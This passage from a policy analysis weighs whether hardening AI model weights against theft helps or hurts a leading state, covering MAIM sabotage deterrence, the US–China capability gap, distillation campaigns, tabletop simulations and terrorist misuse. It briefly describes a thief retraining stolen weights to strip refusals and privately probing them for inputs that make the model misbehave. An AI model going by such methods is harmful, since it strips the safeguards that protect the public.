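The leader might also want the option of threatening to sabotage its rival's AI projects, although most writers imagine the laggard making such threats because it has more reason to fear domination. A laggard could pull ahead through an unexpected discovery or start a process of recursive self-improvement that it could not control. The United States would then want a way to stop it without bombing. If Chinese labs were on isolated networks, American agencies would lose many of their covert methods.

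On this view, heavy fortification is destabilising because it removes rivals' milder options for attack and leaves the more escalatory ones. An isolated network blocks many cyberattacks and hides progress, but a missile can still hit a data centre above ground. Fortification may also look like preparation for a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise against hardening AI projects so much that rivals see a drastic escalation, and warn that an opaque, heavily hardened race would bring panic. Delaney writes that anyone who wants MAIM to work should not pursue security level 5, and should want data centres built in remote places where an attack would kill fewer people. These arguments still allow for protecting weights from terrorists, which takes much less security.

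Theft also has a place on the ladder. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of MAIM suggested that stealing weights is arguably a way of maiming a project, since it narrows the gap between the two states. If so, it is an unusually mild way, because the leader keeps its model and nobody is hurt.

### What a laggard does when it cannot steal

Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for any American project to build superintelligence. If espionage works, China can keep pace by stealing results the project paid for. If espionage fails, China faces a decisive military disadvantage and may attack the project before it is finished. China might reason that a limited cyber, conventional or even tactical nuclear strike could remove the American lead without starting a full nuclear war.

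They see only three ways out, all unpromising. China might not realise what superintelligence would mean, but then the United States would have no race to win. The United States might hide its progress, which would be very hard for a project of that size. Or China might believe it could win the race itself, which requires the race to be dangerously close.

The dilemma depends on the assumption that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman do not defend this assumption. They borrow it from people who want to race, to show that racing is dangerous even if it is true. If AI strengthens a country only incrementally, being behind is unpleasant but no reason to risk a war.

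Hardening would also leave a laggard some chance of stealing weights, as well as its own research and whatever it could learn from published models. Katzke and Futerman concede that perfect security is impossible, and note that even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Hendrycks and Khoja come closest to predicting an attack when they discuss Russia. They suggest that states with weak AI programmes might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of both disrupting their rivals' projects and stealing their best models. China is much better placed to catch up by itself, so hardening is less likely to make it desperate.

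Still, the mechanism is plausible for China too. Delaney says one reason China might not attack is that it may expect to follow the United States closely, perhaps by stealing poorly secured weights well into an intelligence explosion. Better security would weaken that reason. He puts the chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power to an American superintelligence at about 70%. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would mount attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and a further 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Together, these give MAIM about a 25% chance of working as proposed. On the same numbers, the chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down, which is the outcome to fear most, is about 17% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). These are one analyst's guesses, and he doesn't estimate how much they would change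 if American labs reached SL5.

Katzke and Futerman propose that both states give up the race. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2 and leaves its rival with 0. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so restraint is better whenever p is above one in nine. With payoffs like these, a leader could do better by holding back even if it thought the laggard would probably race. But hardening does not by itself commit either state to restraint, so the dilemma remains.

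### What happened in 43 simulated races

Nobody has seen two great powers race for superintelligence, but several hundred people have simulated a race between governments and AI companies in *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop exercise. Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed 43 games, totaling almost 200 hours, that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

The basic format has four teams, two playing states and two playing technology companies. Each turn represents about two years. In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and divides its research effort among lines of AI development. It may keep its choices secret. The facilitator then decides what happens, considering each team's budget and its diplomatic, military and cyber strength, and often rolling dice. Most games had 8 to 12 players. At least 39 of the 43 games included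 people who worked in AI development or governance, or were training to do so.

Theft was among the most common events in the games. The facilitators report that teams repeatedly stole model weights or algorithmic secrets, often covertly, and that victims frequently discovered late in the game that they had lost their lead. By then, one bloc often led in AI research while the other had greater cyber strength, and the second could break in even when the first had pooled its defences. The facilitators give no count and group weights with algorithmic secrets, so it is unclear how often players stole weights in particular.

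The side that was behind also attacked in "quite a few games", sometimes with a cyber operation and sometimes with military force, to try to stop the leader from reaching the most advanced AI. This fits the second half of Katzke and Futerman's dilemma. But the facilitators do not distinguish games in which theft had failed from those in which it had succeeded, and that is the comparison that matters here. Their view of theft runs counter to MAIM. They regard a failure to secure AI systems as one of the most likely triggers of open conflict late in a race, because a sudden theft upsets everyone's expectations. At other times, a late theft led the two sides to negotiate.

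No team delayed deploying its most advanced system because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. This is discouraging for a laggard that hopes a more secure leader will use its lead to slow down. The facilitators also came to believe that a good outcome often required the states to agree beforehand that each would keep its autonomy, whoever won. If they are right, the leader can use such an agreement to reassure a desperate laggard and still secure its labs.

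All of this is weak evidence about what governments would do. The facilitators helped to design the game, judged its events and wrote the study, and they filled in a record for only 17 of the 43 games. Most sessions took place in Britain, the United States or online, and many of the players who represented Beijing were Westerners. Players are also in no danger of dying in a war they start, and the rules encourage theft by giving every team cyber strength to use. Such games are useful for finding moves that tempt intelligent people once they are in a race, but they provide almost no evidence of how likely those moves are.

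### Doubts about watching and sabotage

MAIM's critics question whether states could carry it out. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, relies on states detecting a dangerous project in time, and Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, doubts that they would. A breakthrough might come faster than spies can report it, and research is spread across many labs, some with several sites. A state can also plant false information to look less advanced and so try to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act.

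Others doubt that the threat would deter. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists what deterrence needs: clear limits that the other side knows about and outsiders can monitor, the ability and will to carry out the threat, a large enough penalty, and an opponent who weighs gains and losses as expected.

 

Wildeford and Delaney think AI fails several of these tests. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so a leader can advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Even a rival that knows a model exists may be unable to judge how dangerous it is. Sabotage might not work for long, because a state can rebuild data centres and move training elsewhere. It also risks nuclear retaliation, since the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer to risk American domination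 rather than nuclear war.

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that the threatened penalty is no worse than giving in. A state loses its AI project if it complies or if it defies the threat and is sabotaged, but defiance offers some chance of keeping the project. RAND's Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr make much the same objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). Hendrycks and Khoja answer that repeated, escalating sabotage would still slow a determined rival, force it to spend on defences and push it towards less dangerous methods. They also point out that vague threats can work. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks would bring nuclear retaliation, and no rival has taken down its power grid.

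The critics' argument partly supports the premise that the leader loses little. If sabotage would not deter a Chinese project, the United States gives up less when Chinese labs harden against it. The argument is less reassuring about the leader's own hardening, because a threat that fails to deter can still be followed by an attack. A laggard that cannot see into the leader's labs may also attack by mistake.

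Some people would harden the weights anyway. Arnold calls for near-military security, and Covino and Delaney call for federal help. All three treat stolen weights simply as a loss to the United States. Wildeford and Delaney describe a more aggressive version, in which the United States hardens its projects, conceals their progress and promises massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreement on limits, and it keeps open the possibility of a decisive American victory, which is what a laggard would fear.

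RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make a more cautious case for resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want to deter conflict by making the AI ecosystem better able to withstand disruption, and they draw on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to favour nuclear forces that could survive a first strike, since neither side would gain by attacking forces it couldn't destroy.

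The comparison with missile submarines is imperfect because a submarine that survives an attack lets its owner retaliate, while an AI project that survives may let its owner dominate the attacker. A laggard might therefore strike early, before the leader's defences are complete. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* pairs resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. A laggard has less reason to attack a fortified project if it believes the leader will not use that project to dominate others.

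## How far stolen weights would carry the state behind

Better security hurts a laggard most if it relies on theft to catch up. Whether China could catch up this way depends on how far behind it is and how much of the gap a copied model would close.

### The gap in late 2026

At the start of December 2026, the best model a Chinese lab had published was about three months behind the American frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models by their scores on an index that combines many tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to match the score of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and it had done so 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it had grown by a day each day since then because no stronger open model followed.

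Most other estimates are higher. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in spring 2026, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In November Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that the gap could reach nine months. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute takes the opposite view. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, he wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", cited in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

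Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) found Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on an index that gives 58% of its weight to agents and short coding problems. It was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's index, which estimates how hard each test is and infers a single underlying level of ability. Models also score higher on public tests when their developers can practise on them. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap between open and closed models at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

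Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence measured a 6% shortfall in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and by October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%. Converting these figures into months requires knowing how fast scores rise. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro was three months behind the leading American model and scored 8% lower (337 against 368).

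The gap is usually measured by how long ago the leader had what the laggard has now. A state deciding whether to steal weights would care more about how long it would take to build what the leader has now. By scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, in March 2027. That 11-month wait is about twice the gap measured the usual way on the same index.

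All these comparisons date a model by its release, but a thief could steal it earlier. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. A thief would presumably target the newest model inside the lab, so a theft could advance the state behind by more than the gap between public releases suggests.

The gap in computing power is much wider. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports Epoch AI's October 2026 figures, which give the United States 72% of the AI computing power acquired worldwide since 2022, and 78% of that acquired in the first half of 2026. China has about 10% of the computing power but 18% of the chips, because it relies more on weaker ones.

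Chinese sources disagree with each other even more. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power and was therefore two years behind (Cheung and Wang 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). The academician Wu Hequan put China's share of the world's computing capacity at 21% and America's at 46% (Li 2026, *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*). Wu's figures are for computing capacity in general, while Liang was talking to investors about the limits on his own business. Depending on the source, the American advantage is about two to one, seven to one or 20 to one.

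National totals may also miss chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia. Anthropic competes with these firms and wants tighter chip controls, so it has an interest in how people see the gap.

### What a thief can do with the file

The simplest use of stolen weights is to run them. Scaling01 repeats a rumour that Mythos has 10 trillion weights. Stored at one byte each, they would fill 10 terabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so one copy would need at least 71 chips, plus more to hold the text the model was processing. Any major Chinese lab could manage that. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) explains that in January 2026 Washington began reviewing H200 sales to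 Chinese commercial buyers case by case instead of presuming refusal, which opened a possible legal route to buying the chips.

The thief can also train the model further, to remove its refusals or to adapt it to military or intelligence work using classified data that no government would send to a foreign company. If the leader's companies and agencies use the same model, the thief can test attacks on his copy in private, as often as he likes, until he finds inputs that make it misbehave.

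Having the weights also makes distillation more effective. A customer who queries a model over the internet sees only the text the developer chooses to return, while a thief with the weights can see the probability the model gives to every possible next word and any reasoning the developer hides. The thief can use this to train smaller models that suit his own chips, then sell or publish them as his own work without revealing the theft.

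The most valuable use of stolen weights may be AI research. A stolen model can write code, plan experiments and grade the answers of a weaker model in training. According to Just Security, DeepSeek already used Anthropic's Claude for grading, without having its weights. Scaling01 estimates that the length of software task a model can handle doubles about every four months, so a model eight months ahead could handle tasks four times as long. But the benefit would vary by task. Kimi K3 already matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, so stealing Fable 5's weights would have added little to that work.

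### Why the gain runs out

A state can easily run one copy of a stolen model, but running millions takes many chips. If both states had the same model and the United States had seven times the computing power, it could run roughly seven times as many copies. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would soon match American ones, but argued that the United States would keep an advantage in total computing power, which matters for using AI throughout the economy.

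Home-made chips won't fill the shortage soon. Liang said it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's, and Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Research needs chips as well. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that AI labs use most of their computing power for experiments. A lab might get ideas for a thousand good experiments from a stolen model but have enough chips to run only a hundred.

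A stolen model also loses value over time. Suppose the laggard is eight months behind, as CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be, and both states advance at the same steady pace. On 1 January the laggard steals the leader's newest model. By 1 May the leader is four months ahead of the stolen model, and the laggard's own labs are four months behind it. By 1 September those labs have matched the stolen model without using it, and the laggard is eight months behind again.

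The laggard's advantage from the theft shrinks from eight months to nothing over eight months. It averages four months, so the total benefit is 4 × 8 = 32. If the laggard needs two months to work out the architecture and get the model running on its chips, the advantage starts at six months and lasts for six, for a total of 18. The two-month delay is a quarter of the period but reduces the benefit by 44%.

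The laggard would gain more if it could improve the stolen model. If its engineers advanced that model at half the leader's pace, it would stay ahead of their own models for 16 months instead of eight, and the total benefit would double to 64. If they only used the stolen model to make their own research 25% faster, their own models would match it after 6.4 months. The leader would then be 6.4 months ahead instead of eight, and the laggard would keep that 1.6-month gain.

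This estimate uses the invented chances of theft from earlier. With a 0.30 chance of such a theft each year and a benefit of 32, spying would narrow the gap by about 0.8 months on average over the long run (0.30 × 32 / 12). If hardening cut the chance to 0.05, spying would narrow the gap by about 0.13 months, so the laggard would lose roughly three weeks. The earlier estimate of what hardening saves the leader was larger because it treated a stolen lead as permanently lost.

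An agent who could copy every new model as it appeared would be far more valuable. The laggard would then always have something close to the leader's best model, and theft would be a main route to catching up, limited only by chips. The example also assumes steady progress. If AI began to speed up AI research, the leader would surpass a stolen model sooner, but in the meantime the stolen model could also speed up the laggard's research.

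The thief also doesn't learn how to make the next model. The weights don't include the training data, the tasks the model practised on by trial and error, or the record of what the developer tried and abandoned. Even a lab that knew exactly how a rival had built its model would need to train its own, which Epoch AI supposes might take three months. Working out the method takes longer. A small academic team needed about seven months to nearly reproduce AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, from limited public information.

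### What Chinese labs get by distillation

If Chinese labs can already copy much of what American models do, they need the weights less. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026) accuses six named firms of doing this since at least late 2024. The agencies say that the firms extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. They also say that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but not that it directed them.

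American developers bar Chinese firms from their models, so the firms go through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. The agencies say the firms also buy premium subscriptions in bulk to share among teams, and switch routes automatically when a developer blocks one. Anthropic has published its own counts for four of the six, which the American think tank SCSP collects in its report *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*.

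| Firm | What the three agencies allege | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Distilled Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its own | Over 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | Distilled Claude and Gemini models in late 2025 for its M2 model | Over 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | Used Claude Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3 | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | Distilled since at least late 2024 for its R1 and V3 models | Over 150,000 |
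| StepFun | Distilled Claude and GPT-5 models in 2025 and 2026 for Step 4 | No count |
| Z.AI | Took billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 data by mid-2026 | No count |

The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is the core of these firms' strategy rather than a supplement to it. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how much the firms wanted the data but not how much it improved their models. Just Security, which favours sanctions, concedes that outsiders can hardly measure that improvement. SCSP likewise warns that test scores cannot separate Chinese labs' gains from distillation from the gains they made through their own engineering.

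Some of the agencies' dates also look wrong. They say DeepSeek distilled several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. This doesn't undermine the main accusation, but it is a reason not to rely on the details.

Fable 5 came out only 37 days before Kimi K3. If Moonshot distilled Fable 5 by training Kimi K3 on its answers, it must have done so late in training, because it could hardly have trained a model of 2.8 trillion weights from scratch in that time. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi reached a similar view from the model's behaviour. He thought it was "somewhat distilled" and about six months behind overall, with the later stages of its training closer to the frontier than the first.

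Epoch AI has tried to estimate how far distillation could make up for having a tenth of a rival lab's computing power. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones, a version with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition on which R1 scored 79.8%. A version with 1.5 billion weights scored only 28.9%. From this and other cases, Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap severalfold but doesn't close it. Distillation also needs little data. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distill R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

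#### The case that distillation is ordinary practice

DeepSeek had already answered an earlier version of the charge in 2025, when its researchers published their paper on R1 in *Nature*. They said they had not trained R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models, but accepted that the underlying model had learned from web pages, some of which contained text written by other companies' AI.

Much of the American industry rejects the word "theft" too. In the summer of 2026, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and more than 20 other companies signed a letter opposing a ban on open weights, according to an article by Elly Rostoum for CEPA, a Washington think tank. The companies denied that Kimi K3 was built on stolen material and said that every major lab uses distillation. They said narrower legal and commercial rules should deal with unlawful copying. OpenAI signed a few days later, although it had told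 Congress in February that DeepSeek's staff had found ways around its restrictions to harvest its models' answers.

*US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that borrowing also goes the other way, with prominent American developers now building products on Chinese open models. Just Security acknowledges the awkward precedent that American labs trained their models on material scraped from the internet, perhaps unlawfully in some cases.

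The three agencies agree that distillation is a legitimate technique. They object to fake accounts, hidden locations and broken terms of use, which the industry's letter does not really defend. But a model learns the same things from the answers however the lab obtained them. Whether or not it is theft, distillation gives Chinese labs some of what stolen weights would.

Beijing has started to see China as a possible victim of theft. Cheung and Wang describe meetings where the Ministry of Commerce discussed limits on the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.AI). Officials there raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

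Some Chinese experts worry that copying will hold their labs back. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has warned that relying on distillation may hurt China, as Stenlund (2026) reports in *Kina har blivit beroende av att kopiera amerikanska AI-modeller*. A lab that learns from another lab's answers has difficulty overtaking it, and so would a lab that relied on stolen weights.

Distillation is least useful for abilities that the leader withholds. Developers can have their models refuse dangerous questions or keep their strongest models off the market, which leaves a laggard no answers to copy. This may be why Kimi K3 was weaker at hacking than at coding. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the latest frontier models, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible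 explanation. Stolen weights would include the withheld abilities, so the more the leading labs withhold, the more a laggard would gain from theft over distillation.

### Other ways to catch up

Tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into what is home-grown and what comes from the United States through channels such as smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and researchers who return from abroad. Hardening weights would block only part of the espionage.

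Algorithmic secrets may be worth more than weights to a laggard that has enough chips, because they help it build the next model as well as the current one. However, Epoch AI doubts that copied methods favour the laggard much, because the leader can copy too, especially from labs that publish their work. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, which they would not need to do if they could copy the results they needed.

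Companies can acquire know-how legally by hiring researchers. Yang Zhilin earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and interned at Google Brain and Meta. Rostoum writes that he then turned down a job at Apple and returned to China to found Moonshot. But most Chinese AI researchers who join American institutions stay in the United States, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living.

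Epoch AI thinks chips matter more than any of this, and China has several ways to get them. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced chips to China. Just Security quotes an American official who believes DeepSeek trained a recent model on smuggled Blackwell chips, Nvidia's fastest. Extra chips would also make stolen weights more useful to a laggard, so export controls and hardened weights reinforce each other.

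Chinese labs also do original research. DeepSeek developed ways to handle long texts and do reinforcement learning with fewer computing resources. The newsletter writer mtslive, in *America First*, is certain that Kimi K3 borrowed from American models, but says that borrowing doesn't explain all of its abilities and that American labs have adopted several Chinese techniques. Even so, Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a lab with fewer chips to innovate faster than one with more, and Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie has said that the gap may be widening.

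### Whether any state has stolen frontier weights

No public evidence shows that a state has stolen the weights of a closed frontier model. The known espionage cases involve know-how, the distillation campaigns collected models' answers, and the models that RAND counts as leaked did not reach the public through a foreign intelligence service.

The lack of a publicly known theft proves little, because a theft can go unnoticed and neither the thief nor the victim has much reason to announce it. The distillation campaigns may be better evidence. By Anthropic's count, Chinese firms used roughly 49,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude. A lab with Claude's weights could have produced as many answers as it liked without the accounts. So these firms probably did not have the weights, though an intelligence service might have them without sharing them.

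### What espionage achieved in the past

The best measurement of what industrial spying is worth comes from East Germany, whose foreign intelligence service logged the information that informants sent from the West between 1970 and 1989. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson matched these reports to industries and compared each industry's productivity in East and West Germany over time. East German industries that received more stolen information fell less far behind those in the West. They estimate that the average productivity gap at the end of the Cold War would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without espionage.

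East Germany got a real return from its spying, but after two decades of intensive effort it was still far behind West Germany. A few high-quality reports produced most of the benefit, which was greatest in industries already close to the West German frontier. Both findings suggest that China would gain more from stealing weights than East Germany did from the average stolen document, since Chinese labs are close to the frontier and a frontier model is about the most valuable single item a spy could steal.

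The Soviet atomic bomb is a famous success of technological espionage. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. The bomb the Soviet Union tested in August 1949 was essentially a copy. Drawing on Soviet documents and participants' recollections, David Holloway concluded in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that espionage saved the project one or two years. Soviet physicists could have designed a bomb themselves, and in 1951 they tested their own design, which was lighter and more powerful. For much of the project, the pace depended on how quickly the country could find and process uranium, which espionage could not supply. The supply of chips may similarly limit a state with stolen weights.

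But saving one or two years mattered a great deal in 1949, because an atomic bomb stays useful after a rival builds a better one. A stolen model would stay useful in the same way only if it crossed some threshold, such as the ability to find flaws in most of the world's software.

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that stealing designs has become less rewarding. They compare Germany's response to HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship of 1906, with China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter. Germany built comparable ships within a few years. China had decades of American experience to study and carried out extensive cyber espionage, yet it struggled to match the F-22's engines and stealth.

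They attribute the difference to complexity. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of software, while the F-22 has 1.7 million. When so many parts must work together, much of the necessary knowledge lies in engineers' experience and in specialised factories, and stolen files do not contain it. China has since fitted its J-20 stealth fighter with its own engines, so the barrier only delayed it.

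The Gillis' argument applies only partly to model weights. Someone who steals an aircraft design must still learn to build the aircraft, but a stolen model works as soon as the thief has the chips to run it. Stolen weights should therefore be useful much sooner than stolen blueprints. The argument applies again when the thief wants to build a successor, because that requires the experience that produced the original.

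Jason Matheny, RAND's president, regards stealing weights as a bargain for China because breaking into a lab costs so little compared with training a frontier model. He is surely right about the cost, but that doesn't make theft a main route to catching up. In the example above, a single theft gave the laggard an advantage that averaged four months and vanished after eight. A laggard that agreed to give up chances to steal weights would lose something valuable, but most of its progress would still depend on chips, distillation and its own researchers. It would lose considerably more if its agents could otherwise copy each new model as it appeared, or if American labs stopped selling access to their best models.

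## What each side gains against terrorists

The usual reply to the asymmetry argument is that both governments fear terrorists with a stolen frontier model more than they value stealing from each other. If one theft gives a laggard only a few months' advantage, even a modest fear would outweigh that gain. But the fear has to be of stolen weights in particular, because terrorists can already rent good models cheaply and download slightly worse ones for free.

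### What the weights would add

The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. *AI risks from non-state actors* is a set of essays by members of both delegations. In it, Chan lists what terrorists and criminals could do with advanced AI. They could send hundreds or thousands of AI agents to look for weaknesses in a bank or a power company, or get step-by-step help with a biological or chemical weapon, including where to find the materials. Chan also mentions fake videos, personalised scam emails, attack planning and cheap drones that find their own targets.

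Much of this requires no stolen weights, since an ordinary model will write a scam email or help draw up a list of targets. Stolen weights are most useful for the abilities that developers withhold. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's filters block advanced questions about breaking into computers. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Anthropic also limited Mythos, which had found long-standing flaws in widely used software, to organisations it trusted.

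Government tests give a rough idea of what a thief would gain. When UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American testing bodies, compared Kimi K3 with American models in July 2026, they switched off the external safeguards around the American ones, which is close to the position a thief would be in. One test used 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The strongest American models ran code of their choosing on the target, the most serious kind of break-in, in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

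In another test, models attacked a simulated company network of about 20 computers, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The two best closed models completed the attack in six and seven of ten attempts, and Kimi K3 in one. Nobody was defending the network, and its designers had left a way through it, so models would probably do worse against a well-run bank.

The tests cover only hacking. To make a biological weapon, a terrorist with the model weights would still need a laboratory, materials and practical skill, though the weights might help someone who already had these. Qi Haotian, who wrote one of the Chinese responses to Chan, thinks AI tools for biology are most dangerous when combined with weak oversight of laboratories, easy movement of materials across borders and know-how shared online.

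### Who could steal and run a frontier model

With the leading American labs at about SL3, amateurs are unlikely to succeed. A rich criminal gang might, particularly if it bribed an employee.

Running the model is less of an obstacle than it sounds. Assuming an H200 chip rents for $4 an hour, the 71 chips needed for a model of Mythos's rumoured size would cost about $6,800 a day. Kimi K3 is smaller and would need only about 20 chips, or $1,900 a day. A successful ransomware gang could afford either, though it might find hiding its activity from the company renting out the chips harder than paying for them.

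However, one running copy is far fewer than the thousands of agents that Chan describes. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little, because most people lack the computing power to run a top model on a scale that would threaten China's security. The United States has the computing power, but it also has better models. Zhipu publishes weights, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but Webster makes a similar point. Anthropic found so many flaws using Mythos partly because it had skilled security staff and a lot of computing power. An attacker would need expertise and resources as well as the model.

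ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a set of fictional scenarios with commentary, describes a Chinese lab publishing a model as good at hacking as Mythos. It assumes that many terrorists and criminal syndicates could get enough server racks to use it. That seems right for criminals but doubtful for most terrorist groups. After a theft, though, that difference may not last long, because a gang can sell copies of the model and keep its own.

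The public record of 2026 does not show how much stolen weights would add to what attackers can already do. People have misused American models through ordinary accounts, resellers offer access where developers forbid it, and anyone can download a Chinese model. No attack reported so far is known to have involved weights stolen from a leading lab, and attackers evidently had easier options. Stolen weights may still be useful to them, since nobody has yet seen what a criminal group would do with a frontier model without safeguards. Models also improved so quickly during the year that incidents from the spring are weak evidence of what the best models could do by December.

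### What the two governments say they fear

China's stated fears are similar to America's. In October 2026, when Beijing proposed new export controls on AI, a Commerce Ministry spokesperson said that technology for generating malicious code could be used to attack critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems. The spokesperson added that it could harm both China's national security and humanity's common security if non-state actors obtained it (谢 and 黄, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, for the state news agency Xinhua).

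Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper report in The Wire China that the Cyberspace Administration of China urged developers of open models to look harder for security flaws, and that a leading government-affiliated think tank tested 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks. They also cite a US executive order of 2 June 2026 that set up voluntary testing of high-risk models before release and directed agencies to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. American media reported that misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors was one of three AI topics planned for the presidents' summit in May, though neither government confirmed it.

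American politicians, however, often worry more about China than about terrorists. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese AI models, and none of its five main findings mentions terrorists. The findings cover how widely American companies use the models, why the models are so attractive, how much Chinese labs took from American ones, Beijing's strategy of making other countries dependent on its technology, and risks in the models' behaviour that ordinary tests may miss. The foreword compares the models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later paid billions to remove.

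Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, shares this worry about dependence and considers the contest over whose models the rest of the world will build on more important than bioweapons and hacking, though those risks are real. A government that shares this view will judge an agreement mainly by its effect on that contest and only secondarily by what it does about terrorists.

The participants in the Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue are more hopeful. Zheng Lefeng, responding to Chan, writes that China and the United States have "highly overlapping threat perceptions" and that cooperation against terrorists is easier than most because it need not limit either country's own AI. Yet the same essay says that "differing threat perceptions" helped to prevent any substantive result when the two governments held their first AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. Both statements may be true, since the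 governments can agree that terrorists with AI are dangerous and still disagree about how this danger ranks against others. Whether a laggard should accept hardening depends on that ranking, because it has to weigh the danger of terrorists stealing weights against the benefit of stealing them itself.

Qi Haotian's essay suggests what other concerns are weighed against the danger in China. Qi supports cooperation on specific uses, such as guardrails on chemical and biological questions, but opposes broad limits on the spread of AI capabilities, which might hold back poorer countries. Michael O'Hanlon of the American delegation doubts that joint measures will be enough unless the major powers stop using advanced technology against each other. All these authors take part in a dialogue meant to find common ground, so their agreement is only weak evidence of what their governments would do.

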